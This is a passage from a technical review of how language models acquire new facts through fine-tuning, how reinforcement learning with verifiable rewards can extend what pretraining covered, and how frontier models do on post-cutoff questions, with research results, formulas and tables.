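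The held-out domains were also fairly familiar to the base model. Before any training on MegaWikiQA, its accuracy on them was about 4.8% above its average for the other domains. The researchers say this is why loss on the held-out domains, in the template wording, was close to loss on the training domains. The most useful comparison is therefore between the two wordings of the held-out questions. Full fine-tuning reduced loss by 34% with the template wording and by 15% with the unfamiliar wording. Unfamiliar wording seems to have mattered more than the unfamiliar domain.

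It is harder to tell whether the hypernetwork is better. The exponents don't show which method has the lowest loss. On the training domains, the fitted curves for a 7-billion-parameter model give a loss of about 0.32 with full fine-tuning, 0.38 with LoRA and 0.43 with the hypernetwork. The hypernetwork also grew from about 0.3 to 2.8 billion parameters as the main model grew, and the full fine-tuning curve has only four points because the researchers couldn't afford to train the largest model.

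The paper also describes the hypernetwork inconsistently. In one place the model uses a fixed correction at test time without access to the facts, but elsewhere the corrections depend on facts supplied at inference. If the hypernetwork received the relevant fact with each test question, it had a much easier task than the fine-tuned models. The exponents are decent evidence that scale helps less with rephrased questions, but weak evidence that hypernetworks make injected facts more usable.

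### Why new facts are slow to learn and can displace old ones

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested whether it matters in fine-tuning if a fact is familiar from pretraining. They asked Google's PaLM 2-S each question many times, with different examples in the prompt, and labelled a fact "unknown" if the model never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts.

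The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly. This is probably because an unfamiliar fact needs a new association, while a familiar one already has a fairly high probability, so training mostly has to teach the model the answer format.

As the model learned the unknown facts, it got worse at answering other questions. The researchers summarised the effect with a linear formula:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

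K is the number of known facts the model has learned to answer in training, as a share of all training examples, and U is the same share for unknown facts. If half the examples are known and half unknown, the predicted accuracy is about 40.6% when the model has learned only the known half, and 36.4% when it has learned everything. Learning unknown facts also reduced accuracy on kinds of question that were not in the fine-tuning data, though the coefficient there was smaller, at −3.0.

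Stopping training early avoided most of the damage, because the model had not yet learned many of the unknown facts. Another remedy was to train the model to answer "I don't know" to questions about those facts. It then answered 59% of the test questions and got 62% of those right, so it gave wrong answers to about 22% of all the questions. Without this training, it answered every question and was wrong 57% of the time. But the training also reduced the share of questions it answered correctly, from 43% to 36%.

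Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. Accuracy on old facts again fell, by about 15 percentage points. It stayed stable when they fine-tuned only on known facts, so fine-tuning itself did not cause the drop.

They then taught a model made-up places and the countries they were in. Some names resembled real cities, such as "Bergadena", and others were random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". With a million new facts, the city-like names reduced accuracy on old facts by 39 points, but the codes reduced it by at most 4. The model learned both sets completely, so if limited capacity alone had caused the loss, the codes should have reduced accuracy by a similar amount.

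Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simple model of memory, in which each subject has a list of numbers as its key. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes the answer for Milan towards Greece, in proportion to how similar the two keys are. They tested four kinds of name, with 10,000 new facts each, and forgetting rose steadily with similarity to real cities:

| Kind of name | Average similarity to real cities | Loss of accuracy on old facts |
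|---|---|---|
| Random codes | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| City-like, two parts replaced with code | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| City-like, one part replaced with code | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| City-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The explanation correctly predicts that city-like names do more damage than codes, but it underestimates the difference. In the theory, interference depends on the number of new facts times the average squared similarity. With similarities of 0.71 for city-like names and 0.45 for codes, each name should do about 2.5 times as much damage as a code. In the experiments, 10,000 city-like names did more damage than a million codes.

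The same researchers found a fairly effective remedy, self-distillation, in which they save a copy of the model early in fine-tuning and penalise later versions when their output probabilities move away from the copy's. This cut the loss of old facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly as many new ones. LoRA did not prevent the forgetting. Training only the attention layers did, but the model then learned just 1% of the new facts, so that method suits developers who want to change a model's behaviour without adding facts.

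### When repetition stops helping

Repeating a fact more often helps only up to a point. In *How to inject knowledge efficiently?*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 137 million to 3 billion parameters from scratch. They removed from the corpus any passage that stated one of 28,108 chosen facts, then inserted each fact between 10 and 10,000 times as a short sentence such as "The capital of X is Y". The results are also relevant to continued pretraining.

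Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the facts rose with repetition, peaked and then fell sharply. With enough repetition, models did worse than if they had never seen the facts. The researchers call this memory collapse, and fit it with

P(F) = a × F^b × exp(−cF)

where P is accuracy and F is the number of repetitions. The F^b term represents the benefit of seeing a fact again, and the exponential term represents the harm. Accuracy peaks when F = b/c, so if b were 0.2 and c were 0.0004, the best number of repetitions would be 500. The formula can only hold near the peak, because it eventually falls to zero, while guessing among four options gives 25%.

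Larger models remembered more but peaked after fewer repetitions. Models trained on more text peaked after more repetitions, probably because the repetitions were further apart and the models forgot more in between. Lv and colleagues use the peaks of small models to predict those of larger ones, which could save developers expensive trial runs.

"Memory collapse" may be an inability to use a fact in a new form rather than a loss of memory. The models learned each fact as a statement, but the test asked for it as a question. A model trained on 10,000 copies of the same sentence may still remember that sentence very well. Varying the wording made little difference except in the smallest models, but the researchers tried this only at 100 repetitions per fact. To tell the two explanations apart, they would need to vary the wording at repetition counts past the peak.

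### Presenting a fact in several forms

Training on paraphrases of a text can greatly improve a model's recall of the facts in it. In a 2024 experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li raised recall of facts in made-up biographies from 9.7% to 96.6% by adding paraphrases of each biography to the training data. In *SPA* (2026), a model correctly answered 58.2% of questions about Wikipedia passages after training on five synthetic texts per passage, and did better with 27.

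Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, asked whether it helps more to explain the same material in different ways. They collected 36 computer science papers, legal opinions and medical case reports that were too recent to be in OLMo 2's training data. A language model rewrote each one as a textbook chapter, a blog post and a set of questions and answers, which the researchers call auxiliary views. They resumed pretraining a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model for 100 steps, adding the documents, nine paraphrases, the auxiliary views or a mixture to every step. Every version of the training data had the same number of tokens about the new material.

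The tests covered both stated facts and inferences that required the model to combine information. The second column below gives the log probability of the correct ending of a sentence based on the original document. Values closer to zero are better.

| Training text | Log probability of stated facts | Stated facts, multiple choice | Inferences, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −16.30 | 34.3% | 41.3% |
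| Original document | −10.00 | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| Original and paraphrases | −10.33 | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Original, paraphrases and auxiliary views | −9.56 | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| Auxiliary views only | −11.99 | 42.3% | 50.9% |

A model's ability to recall a text is partly separate from its ability to use it. Training on the original document a hundred times made its wording far more probable but barely improved the model's inferences. Training on the auxiliary views alone gave the best multiple-choice scores, although it left the document's exact wording about seven times less probable than training on the original did.

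There were only 322 multiple-choice questions about inferences, so differences of a few points could be chance, but the pattern was similar in most of the other models tested. The auxiliary views contained the exact target phrases less often than the originals did, so they did not simply give away the answers. They also did not have to come from a strong model, since accuracy on stated facts stayed between 38.5% and 40.5% across eleven ways of generating them, compared with 37.7% for paraphrases. But a model with 1 billion parameters gained little from them, and the advantage grew with model size.

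The experiments also help explain why earlier studies disagreed about paraphrases. With small training batches, repeating the same text soon made models worse, and paraphrases prevented this. Large batches contain more general text, which also seems to prevent the decline, so paraphrases added little.

### Spreading synthetic data over more facts

Developers also must decide how widely to spread their training examples. Li, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling LLM Knowledge Boundaries via Distribution-Optimized Synthesis*, started with 14 million questions and answers from Wikipedia. Their method, KDoS, groups questions on related subjects and has a language model write new ones that combine or extend their facts. It filters out poor questions and chooses among the rest to reach a target density. Density is the number of tokens divided by the volume of a sphere in embedding space whose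 radius is the examples' average distance from their centre. If the examples are too concentrated, KDoS favours ones far from the centre.

They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on the result and tested it on six sets of factual questions. The average accuracies, weighted by the number of questions in each set, were:

| Fine-tuning data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 16.1% |
| Original Wikipedia questions | 17.4% |
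| Synthetic, no control over the mix | 18.3% |
| Synthetic, equal share for each domain | 20.9% |
| Synthetic, hardest examples favoured | 21.5% |
| Synthetic, KDoS | 22.8% |

Controlling the spread mattered more than filtering for quality. Accuracy fell only to 21.7% without the filter, but to 17.6% with neither step. When the data were too dense, loss on the test questions rose sharply. This happened at lower densities in larger models, much as larger models had peaked after fewer repetitions in Lv and colleagues' tests.

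The best densities were between 10^(−4) and 10^4, but this wide range is less informative than it looks because volume depends on the radius raised to the number of dimensions. In 100 dimensions, shrinking the radius by 10% would multiply the density by about 38,000. The best density for one embedding probably won't be the best for another. Li and colleagues removed examples that overlapped with the tests, but a set that covers more of Wikipedia is still likely to contain more of the facts needed for such tests. The gain could therefore come from adding more useful facts, without each fact carrying any further.

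### Whether injection extends coverage

Injecting a fact after pretraining extends data coverage only if the model can combine that fact with others as readily as it combines facts from pretraining. But models can't always combine even the facts from pretraining. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), models recalled single facts almost perfectly after LoRA fine-tuning, but were no better than chance at questions that required two of them. Adding two-step questions to the fine-tuning raised accuracy to only 8% for one group of subjects and left it at chance for a held-out group.

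Including two-step combinations in pretraining worked much better for the subjects they covered, with accuracy of up to 71%. Accuracy on held-out subjects stayed at about 1%, and accuracy on three-step questions stayed at chance for all subjects. The models seem to have learned particular combinations but not how to combine facts in general.

Injecting facts therefore mostly extends a model's coverage to those facts, although good training data can also extend it to closely related questions. Question-answer pairs and varied prompts help a model recognise a fact in new wording, and auxiliary views help with inferences from the same document. No experiment here shows that teaching a model one set of facts makes it much better at answering questions about facts it was not taught.

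The two-step results come from a controlled setting and may not apply to a large model that writes out its reasoning, since it could recall one fact at a time. The Gemini 1.5 experiments suggest that this isn't always enough, because those models struggled to reason with fine-tuned facts, but they are now old. For now, a developer who needs a model to reason with new facts would do better to put them in the prompt, or to train the model on many examples that combine them with other facts.

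## Whether reinforcement learning can go beyond what pretraining covered

Teaching a model new facts requires text that already contains them. In reinforcement learning, however, the model writes its own solutions to problems, and training makes the successful ones more likely, so it could learn to solve problems whose solutions appear in no document. In experiments, models have learned through reinforcement learning to solve longer problems than any in their training data, but only when they already knew the individual steps and sometimes solved the practice problems.

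### Learning from checkable answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses problems whose answers a program can check, such as sums. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) describes the most common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of solutions to each problem, and each solution i gets a reward rᵢ of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes the solution more or less likely according to its advantage:

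Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose two of eight solutions are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right solution has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Every token in a solution gets the same advantage, including the tokens in a mistaken step if the solution still ends correctly.

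If all eight solutions are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. (The full formula adds a tiny number to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.)

Training therefore depends heavily on how often the model succeeds at the start. With a success rate of 1 in 100, the model has about a 72% chance of at least one success in 128 tries, so training can begin. With a rate of 1 in 100,000, the chance is about 0.1%, and the model would need about 69,000 tries for a 50% chance of at least one success.

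Ni, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?*, derive a formal limit. GRPO usually includes a penalty for moving away from the base model, which is the model before reinforcement learning. If the base model solves a problem with probability Q, the best trade-off between reward and penalty gives a success rate of

aQ / (1 − Q + aQ)

where a = e^(1/β) and β is the strength of the penalty. With a = 100, a success rate of 1% rises to about 50%, but a rate of 1 in 100,000 rises only to about 0.1%. A rate of zero stays at zero.

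This limit still lets small probabilities grow greatly when the penalty is weak. With β = 0.001, a is about 10^434, which would turn almost any nonzero chance of success into near certainty. The practical obstacle is then finding the first success. The formula also treats each problem separately, whereas a real model uses the same parameters for all of them, so training on easier problems can raise its chance of solving harder ones.

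### The coverage profile

A base model is a good starting point for reinforcement learning if it rarely gives good answers a negligible probability. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, measure this with the coverage profile, which describes a model and is distinct from data coverage. If good answers y to questions x come from a distribution π, and the model gives them probability π̂, then

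Cov_N = P[ π(y|x) / π̂(y|x) ≥ N ]

This is the probability that the model underweights a randomly drawn good answer by a factor of N or more, so lower values are better.

In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N answers and a checker picks the best one. With a perfect checker, the success rate equals pass@N. Chen and colleagues prove that the coverage profile determines, up to constant factors, how far the answers chosen by best-of-N fall short of good answers.

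Average loss can rank models in the wrong order for this purpose. Suppose that every question has one good answer. Model A always gives it a probability of 10%. Model B gives it 90% on nine questions out of ten and one in a million on the tenth:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 2.30 | 1.48 |
| Cov_50 | 0% | 10% |
| Success with one try | 10% | 81% |
| Success with 50 tries | 99.5% | about 90% |

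Model B has the lower loss and does far better with one try, but more tries hardly help on questions where its probability of producing the correct answer is close to zero.

A model's loss limits its coverage profile. Cov_N is at most the KL divergence divided by (ln N − 1), where the KL divergence is the amount by which the model's loss on whole answers exceeds the lowest possible loss. But this limit is very weak for long answers. If the excess loss is only 0.02 per token, the KL divergence for a 1,000-token answer is 20, and the limit gives no information unless N exceeds about 1.3 billion.

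The paper's main theorem shows that next-token prediction can achieve good coverage even when the KL divergence is large. For example, if an outcome has a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring and the model learns from 1,000 examples, there is about a 90% chance that the outcome never appears in them. A model that copies the observed frequencies then gives it zero probability. Its KL divergence is infinite, but its coverage profile is only 0.01%, because that outcome is the only one it badly underweights. The theorem assumes that training finds the best-fitting model and that the set of possible models includes the true distribution. For a simplified type of language model, the researchers prove that ordinary step-by-step training can give worse coverage on longer answers, and that rescaling the steps can fix this.

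### Testing coverage on graph problems

Chen and colleagues tested these ideas by training small transformers to find paths through graphs. In one experiment, each graph had ten layers, two of which offered a choice between an odd-numbered and an even-numbered point. The right choice followed one rule in 90% of the graphs and the opposite rule in the other 10%. The prompt contained enough information to tell the two kinds of graph apart, but doing so was too hard for the model.

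During fine-tuning, the KL divergence fell steadily, but the coverage profile improved and then got worse as the model fit the common rule more closely at the expense of the rare one. For large N, the coverage profile predicted pass@N better than the KL divergence did, so choosing the checkpoint with the lowest loss would have given a worse model for best-of-N.

Developers usually can't calculate the coverage profile because they don't know the true probabilities of good answers. Chen and colleagues propose comparing checkpoints with each other instead. They pair each checkpoint with every other one and measure the share of held-out examples to which the other checkpoint assigns at least N times as much probability. Each checkpoint's score is the largest of its shares, and they choose the checkpoint with the lowest score. In the graph experiment, this method picked better checkpoints than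 KL divergence did.

A second experiment used paths with 8, 16 or 24 intermediate layers. The final KL divergence grew in proportion to the length of the path, but the coverage profile stayed about the same. About 5% of the graphs followed a rule that the model couldn't learn. Longer paths increased the loss from each failure on these graphs, but did not make the failures more common.

The theory assumes that the pretraining data cover the task, meaning that they contain correct answers with some reasonable probability. A model with good coverage of such data also has fairly good coverage of correct answers, but if the data don't cover the task, a model can match them perfectly and still never produce a correct answer. The theory therefore explains how a model inherits coverage from its data, but not how it could go beyond them. It also uses the probability of an exact response, so it can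 underestimate a model that reaches the right answer by different reasoning. Good coverage is necessary for best-of-N, but the minimum that reinforcement learning needs is still unknown.

### Training beyond the pretrained range

To test whether reinforcement learning can go beyond pretraining, researchers need to know everything the model saw in pretraining. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained models with 100 million parameters from scratch on 10 billion tokens of artificial word problems. A program generated a set of quantities, each calculated from earlier ones, and turned them into a story about zoo animals, schools or film festivals. The pretraining problems took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations to solve.

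The researchers then trained the models using GRPO, with the weak penalty of 0.001, on about 200,000 problems from one of four ranges: 7–10, 9–12, 11–14 or 17–20 operations. They tested the models on problems with up to 20 operations and counted a solution as correct only if every step and the final answer were right.

| Operations in test problem | Base model's pass@128 | Effect of reinforcement learning on pass@128 |
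|---|---|---|
| 2–10 | Nearly 100% | No improvement, whatever the training range |
| 11–14 | Above zero | Improved after training on 11–14 operations |
| 15–20 | Near zero | Improved after training on 11–14 operations |

Pass@128 rose by up to 42 percentage points when the reinforcement learning problems were just beyond the pretrained range. On problems within that range, pass@1 rose but pass@128 did not, so the models only became more reliable at problems they could already solve. The best evidence of extrapolation is the improvement on problems with 15–20 operations after reinforcement learning on problems with 11–14, because neither stage of training included problems that long.

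The choice of training problems mattered a lot. Rewards stopped improving early when the problems had 7–10 operations, which the model had mostly mastered, or 17–20, which it almost never solved. Zhang, Neubig and Yue recommend using problems that a model fails on its first try but sometimes solves when given many tries, and updating the set as the model improves.

Reinforcement learning also helped most when pretraining had left room for improvement. In one comparison, the researchers varied how much of the pretraining data came from the hardest part of the 2–10 operation range. With a 20% share, reinforcement learning raised pass@128 on problems with 15–20 operations by more than 22 points, the largest relative gain. Higher shares produced better models overall, but reinforcement learning improved them less.

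### How much exposure a new context needs

The same study tested whether skills could carry over to a new kind of story. In pretraining, the models saw one kind of story in problems of every length from 2 to 20 operations. They saw a second kind only in two-operation problems, which made up 0%, 0.1%, 1% or 10% of the data. Reinforcement learning then used both kinds equally, at every length.

The models failed to learn the second context when their exposure to it was 0% or 0.1%. With 1% or more, they could solve even its 20-operation problems, and pass@128 rose by up to 60 points. Their correct solutions to easier problems mostly reused patterns of calculation from the first context, but their correct solutions to harder ones were often structured differently.

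The 1% figure shouldn't be taken as a general threshold. In another experiment, the second context also made up only 0.1% of pretraining, but its problems covered all lengths. The models transferred well to it even when reinforcement learning used only the first context, so the kind of exposure seems to matter as well as the amount. The experiments also used only one corpus size, at which 1% is 100 million tokens. A much smaller share might be enough in a corpus of trillions of tokens.

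Transfer to the second context also depended on how much of the reinforcement learning data came from it. When pretraining included 1% of two-operation problems from the second context, models transferred little if that context made up 0–1% of the reinforcement learning data. When it made up 10%, pass@128 on that context rose by more than 76 points. Performance on the first context stayed stable even when reinforcement learning used only the second.

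### An intermediate stage of training

Developers often add a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning called mid-training, which continues pretraining on data closer to the problems that come later. Zhang, Neubig and Yue tested it by splitting a fixed computing budget between mid-training and reinforcement learning, with both stages mostly using problems of 11–14 operations. They counted each reinforcement learning problem as about 20,000 tokens of mid-training, because the model writes six solutions, each up to 2,048 tokens including the problem, and then must process them again to learn from them.

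For problems with 11–14 operations, spending 20% of the budget on reinforcement learning gave the best pass@1. For problems with 15–20 operations, spending 80% was better, and combining the two stages beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 points. The model probably learns to handle slightly longer problems more efficiently from written solutions than from trial and error, and reinforcement learning then extends this ability to harder problems.

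This advantage depended on the compute budget. When it was equivalent to 8.4 billion tokens or more, reinforcement learning alone had the highest pass@128 on the hardest problems, although the 80% split still had the best pass@1. Mid-training therefore seems most useful when compute is limited or when the model has to be right on its first try.

The researchers also tried rewarding correct steps as well as correct answers. This raised pass@1 on problems with 15–20 operations by 4–5% and reduced structural mistakes in the solutions. GRPO treats every token in a solution alike, and rewarding steps partly corrects for this. But it requires a way to check each step, which is easy for artificial arithmetic and much harder for most other problems.

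### The case that reinforcement learning only sharpens existing ability

Many researchers think that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to produce solutions that it could already find. In 2025, Yue and colleagues reported that base models catch up with their trained versions when both get enough tries. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found the same with Qwen3-4B on 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students:

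| Number of tries | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% |
| 128 | 52.5% | 57.1% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% |

Training can raise a model's success rate on the first try while reducing the number of problems it can solve in many tries. Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and zero. Its average chance of solving a problem in one try (pass@1) rises from 16% to 45%, but its average chance of solving a problem at least once in 128 tries (pass@128) falls from about 96% to 50%. Zhang, Lu and colleagues also found that the trained model's solutions were less varied. Among 16 solutions to a problem, the base model used 15.6 different openings on average, while the trained model used 3.2.

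The base model then wrote the solutions, but with the trained model's token substituted wherever the two models' top choices differed. These substitutions changed only about 4% of positions but recovered 90.5% of the improvement in pass@1. Just making the base model start with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35%. The trained model also wrote "Wait" more often, but forcing the base model to write it at fixed points more than halved its accuracy. Choosing the right token at the right moment seems to matter more than imitating the trained model's style.

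This supports the view that the base model already has most of the necessary skills. But the small changes can have large effects, because each borrowed token influences everything that follows. With 256 tries, the combined method solved 67.5% of the problems, about 6 percentage points more than the trained model. It beat the base model by a similar margin, but that difference was not statistically significant. The trained model's choices may therefore be more useful than its own pass@256 suggests, though the experiment doesn't show that training created solutions the base model could never produce.

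"Sharpening" can also mean, more literally, raising the base model's probabilities to a power so that likely texts become even likelier. Zhang, Lu and colleagues tried this with a power of 4. It recovered about 18% of the improvement on MATH-500 and gave no consistent gain on AIME, which has harder problems. The sampling method was approximate and often got stuck repeating itself, so a better version might do more. Still, reinforcement learning seems to do something more selective than making every likely text likelier.

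Allowing many tries can also make the base model look better than it is. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and this test checked only the final answer, so random guessing has about a 23% chance of being right at least once in 256 tries. The base model gave more varied answers than the trained one, so it probably benefited more from luck.

Ni and colleagues tested the sharpening view in small transformers trained from scratch on letter puzzles similar to DataAlchemy's. GRPO improved performance on unfamiliar lengths, symbols and combinations only when these overlapped substantially with what the model already knew. But they used just 1,000 examples for GRPO, compared with about 200,000 in the word-problem study, so more training might have produced larger gains. They found that the benefits for existing models depended on the subject. Qwen2.5-7B improved by 31.2% on mathematics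 and 5.2% on a pharmacology test, while Llama-3.1-8B improved by 1.4% on mathematics and 16.7% on pharmacology. Differences in pretraining are a plausible cause, but nobody outside the companies that trained these models can check this.

### The case for new abilities

Making a model more reliable at individual steps can make long problems solvable. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a problem with five independent steps. If the model gets each step right 30% of the time, it solves the whole problem with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. If training raises the success rate on each step to 70%, that probability rises to 0.7⁵, or about 17%.

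Wang and colleagues treat a 0.24% success rate as effectively zero, but a model with that rate would have about a 27% chance of solving the problem within 128 tries. The argument is stronger for longer problems. On a ten-step problem, the same improvement raises the chance of success within 128 tries from under 0.1% to about 97%.

One study trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on 12,800 single-step problems in four artificial algebraic systems, then tested them on problems with two to five steps. After training, the models could solve some longer problems they had not solved before. Their success on the longer problems correlated with the product of their success rates on the individual steps, with coefficients from 0.69 to 0.96. Training raised the models' average reward but made them worse at some problems, including some with a single step.

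Yuan and colleagues found in 2025 that reinforcement learning let models combine functions in ways that the base model could not. Like most of the evidence that reinforcement learning can teach new abilities, this result came from an artificial task that pretraining had barely covered.

### How far the two views agree

Zhang, Neubig and Yue argue that the two sides have mostly tested different kinds of problem. Studies that find only sharpening use ordinary mathematics and code, which pretraining covers well, while studies that find new abilities use tasks that it barely covers. In their own models, reinforcement learning did not improve pass@128 on familiar problems but raised it substantially on longer ones.

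This is a good explanation of much of the disagreement, but it doesn't fully account for the AIME results. The base model failed on 38% of those problems after 256 tries, so there was plenty of room to improve, yet the trained model did no better. The training problems may not have been at the right level of difficulty, or the loss of variety may have cancelled out the gains. We can't tell from the word-problem study which explanation is correct, and the study used only one small model and one kind of reasoning.

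The dispute is partly about definitions. If a model fails 128 times in a row, we can be 95% confident only that its success rate is below about 2.3%. So a solution that appears after reinforcement learning may have had a small probability before it. Someone who counts any nonzero probability as an existing ability will describe almost every gain as sharpening. But going from one success in 100,000 tries to one in five makes a very large difference to users.

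Reinforcement learning is much more likely to extend a model's coverage of problems it can solve by reasoning than its coverage of missing arbitrary facts. Practice on arithmetic can improve steps that many other problems share. A model guessing at random has about a 30% chance of naming a stranger's birthday at least once in 128 tries, and a checker could then teach it the right date. But the information would come from the checker, and learning one birthday would not help with anyone else's.

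### Which problems lead to longer ones

Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, prove that the mix of easy and hard problems can determine whether reinforcement learning works at all. In their task, a model gets two separate chains of points and a starting point on one of them, and must find the last point of that chain. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't always do this in one step, but even a single-layer transformer can do it by writing out the points one at a time.

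Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that a simplified single-layer transformer, rewarded only for its final answer, learns to move straight along the correct chain, provided that enough training problems start near the end. It learns this even though it could also score well by moving back and forth along the chain until it reached the end. The trained model can then solve problems that start further from the end than any in training. Without enough problems that start near the end, its behaviour hardly changes even after an exponentially long training time.

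A model therefore can't always learn from lucky successes. If it starts far from the goal and wanders at random, it will still sometimes get there, but its success probably has little to do with any particular step. A single step in the right direction makes a clear difference to the reward when the model starts nearby. The researchers' experiments with Qwen-based models on mathematical problems agree with the theory.

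Easy problems seem to help as long as the model is still unreliable at them. This probably explains why training on easy problems achieved little in the word-problem study, where the models had mostly mastered those problems in pretraining, but helped Ran-Milo and colleagues' model, which still had to learn how to take a step. Wang and colleagues' single-step problems similarly used unfamiliar algebra.

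### Building long solutions from short ones

A curriculum introduces problems in a deliberate order, usually from easier to harder. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies how a learner could create its own curriculum by splitting long calculations into shorter ones. In the paper's setting, the same unknown rule updates a state at every step, and the learner has to predict the state after T steps. Keeping a running total is a simple example.

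Suppose a model gets a block of 10 steps right half the time. If the blocks are independent, it gets 100 steps right about 0.1% of the time and 1,000 steps right about once in 10^30 tries. Reinforcement learning on the full 1,000-step problem would have practically no successes to learn from. But the model could quickly learn the 10-step problems, because half of its attempts would already succeed. It could then combine the blocks to solve longer problems and learn from those in turn.

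Rajaraman and colleagues prove that a method of this kind needs the original model to have good coverage only at the length of a short block, rather than the full length, which is an exponentially weaker requirement. In a related setting, the learner can obtain the correct state at any step it selects. The number of labels needed for a T-step calculation can then grow more slowly than any fixed positive power of T, whereas labelling every step takes T labels.

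These results depend on two strong simplifications. The rule is deterministic, and the current state contains everything needed for the next step, so any piece of a long calculation is a complete shorter problem. A mathematical proof or a large program may not divide this way, because a later step can depend on a choice made much earlier. The pieces must also be very reliable, since joining 100 pieces that are each 99% accurate gives the right answer only 37% of the time. The learner also needs a way to check its answers to the shorter problems, which is straightforward for a running total but often impossible for an intermediate step in a proof that nobody has written yet.

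## How frontier models do on questions no training document answers

Much of the evidence so far comes from small models and artificial tasks. To test the leading commercial models, researchers have to use questions that are very likely to be new. Some were written after the training cutoff, some give a familiar task strange rules or symbols, and some are problems that nobody had solved before. The best models of 2026 do well on many of them, but it is less clear how far the questions were from the training data.

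### Questions written after the cutoff

In *Time Capsule of Testable Human Knowledge*, Noever and McKee (2026) tested Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model, on clues from the American television quiz show *Jeopardy!*. They used all 529,939 clues in a public collection that runs from 1984 to 2025. The model got 67.0% right overall, and 65.0% right on the 8,950 clues that aired from 2025 onwards, after its training cutoff. The overall figure includes these newer clues, but they make up less than 2% of the total, so excluding them would hardly change it.

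The small gap is good evidence that the model wasn't just reciting memorised clues. But the new clues mostly ask about old facts from history, science and geography, so the model's error on them is closer to in-distribution error. Their recent date alone can't support Noever and McKee's description of the gap as a measure of "out-of-distribution reach".

The result is even compatible with complete failure on new facts. If 3% of the new clues depended on events after the cutoff, and the model got all of those wrong and 67% of the others right, its overall accuracy would be 65%, the same as the actual score. Ruling this out would require scoring the clues about post-cutoff events separately.

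The type of clue mattered much more than its date. Across the whole collection, Qwen got 88% of science clues right but only 58% of wordplay clues, which depend on the letters or sounds of words.

Claude Opus 4.8 scored 96% on 300 clues from the whole collection and 95% on 300 from 2025 onwards. With samples this small, the true gap could easily be three or four points. The bigger problem is that Opus may have trained on some of the later clues. Noever and McKee chose the dividing date for Qwen, a much older model, and don't give a training cutoff for Opus.

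### Models trained only on old text

Questions about later events are easier to find if the training data stop a century ago. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) points out that telling a modern model to ignore everything after some date does not work reliably, so several groups have trained models from scratch on old text. One of the largest, talkie, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, *Introducing talkie*, 2026).

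The researchers measured talkie's surprisal on short descriptions of nearly 5,000 historical events. Surprisal was higher for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, after which it levelled off. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports a similar rise for several models with different cutoffs, using 2,344 events. For some of these models, the rise began shortly before the cutoff, probably because few documents had yet discussed the most recent events, which would make them rare in the training data rather than missing.

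Levine and colleagues also tested whether models with no computer programs in their training data could write one. They put some Python functions in the prompt as examples and gave each model 100 tries at each problem in HumanEval, a standard programming test. The old-text models solved some problems, and larger ones solved more, but they did far worse than models of the same design trained on web pages. Every correct program was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, Talkie was given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the matching decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

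Writing Python is one of the cleanest tests of extrapolation for a fairly large model whose training text ends around 1930, because the language did not exist until decades later. The model could learn a little of this new kind of task from the prompt, but models with code in their training data did far better. Some of that gap may come from the lower quality of the old text. In a separate experiment, models trained on pages transcribed by standard scanning software learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same pages, though simple cleaning raised this to about 70%.

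To compare general ability, the researchers used the same amount of computing power to train a "modern twin" of talkie on web pages. Talkie did about as well as its twin on basic language understanding and numeracy, but worse on tests of knowledge. Removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The remaining half could come from transcription errors, differences in subject matter, or both.

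Later information can also leak into the training data, for example through a modern introduction to an old book. Talkie can give some details about the Second World War and the United Nations. So if such a model seems to anticipate a later discovery, researchers first have to check that its training data didn't describe it. Leakage can happen after pretraining too. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* is a model trained on text from before 1900, then trained with reinforcement learning to reason about observations that the physics of the time could not explain, such as the photoelectric effect. It scored 0.58 on its developer's physics evaluation. However, somebody who knew twentieth-century physics had to choose those observations, and choosing them was a large part of the original discovery.

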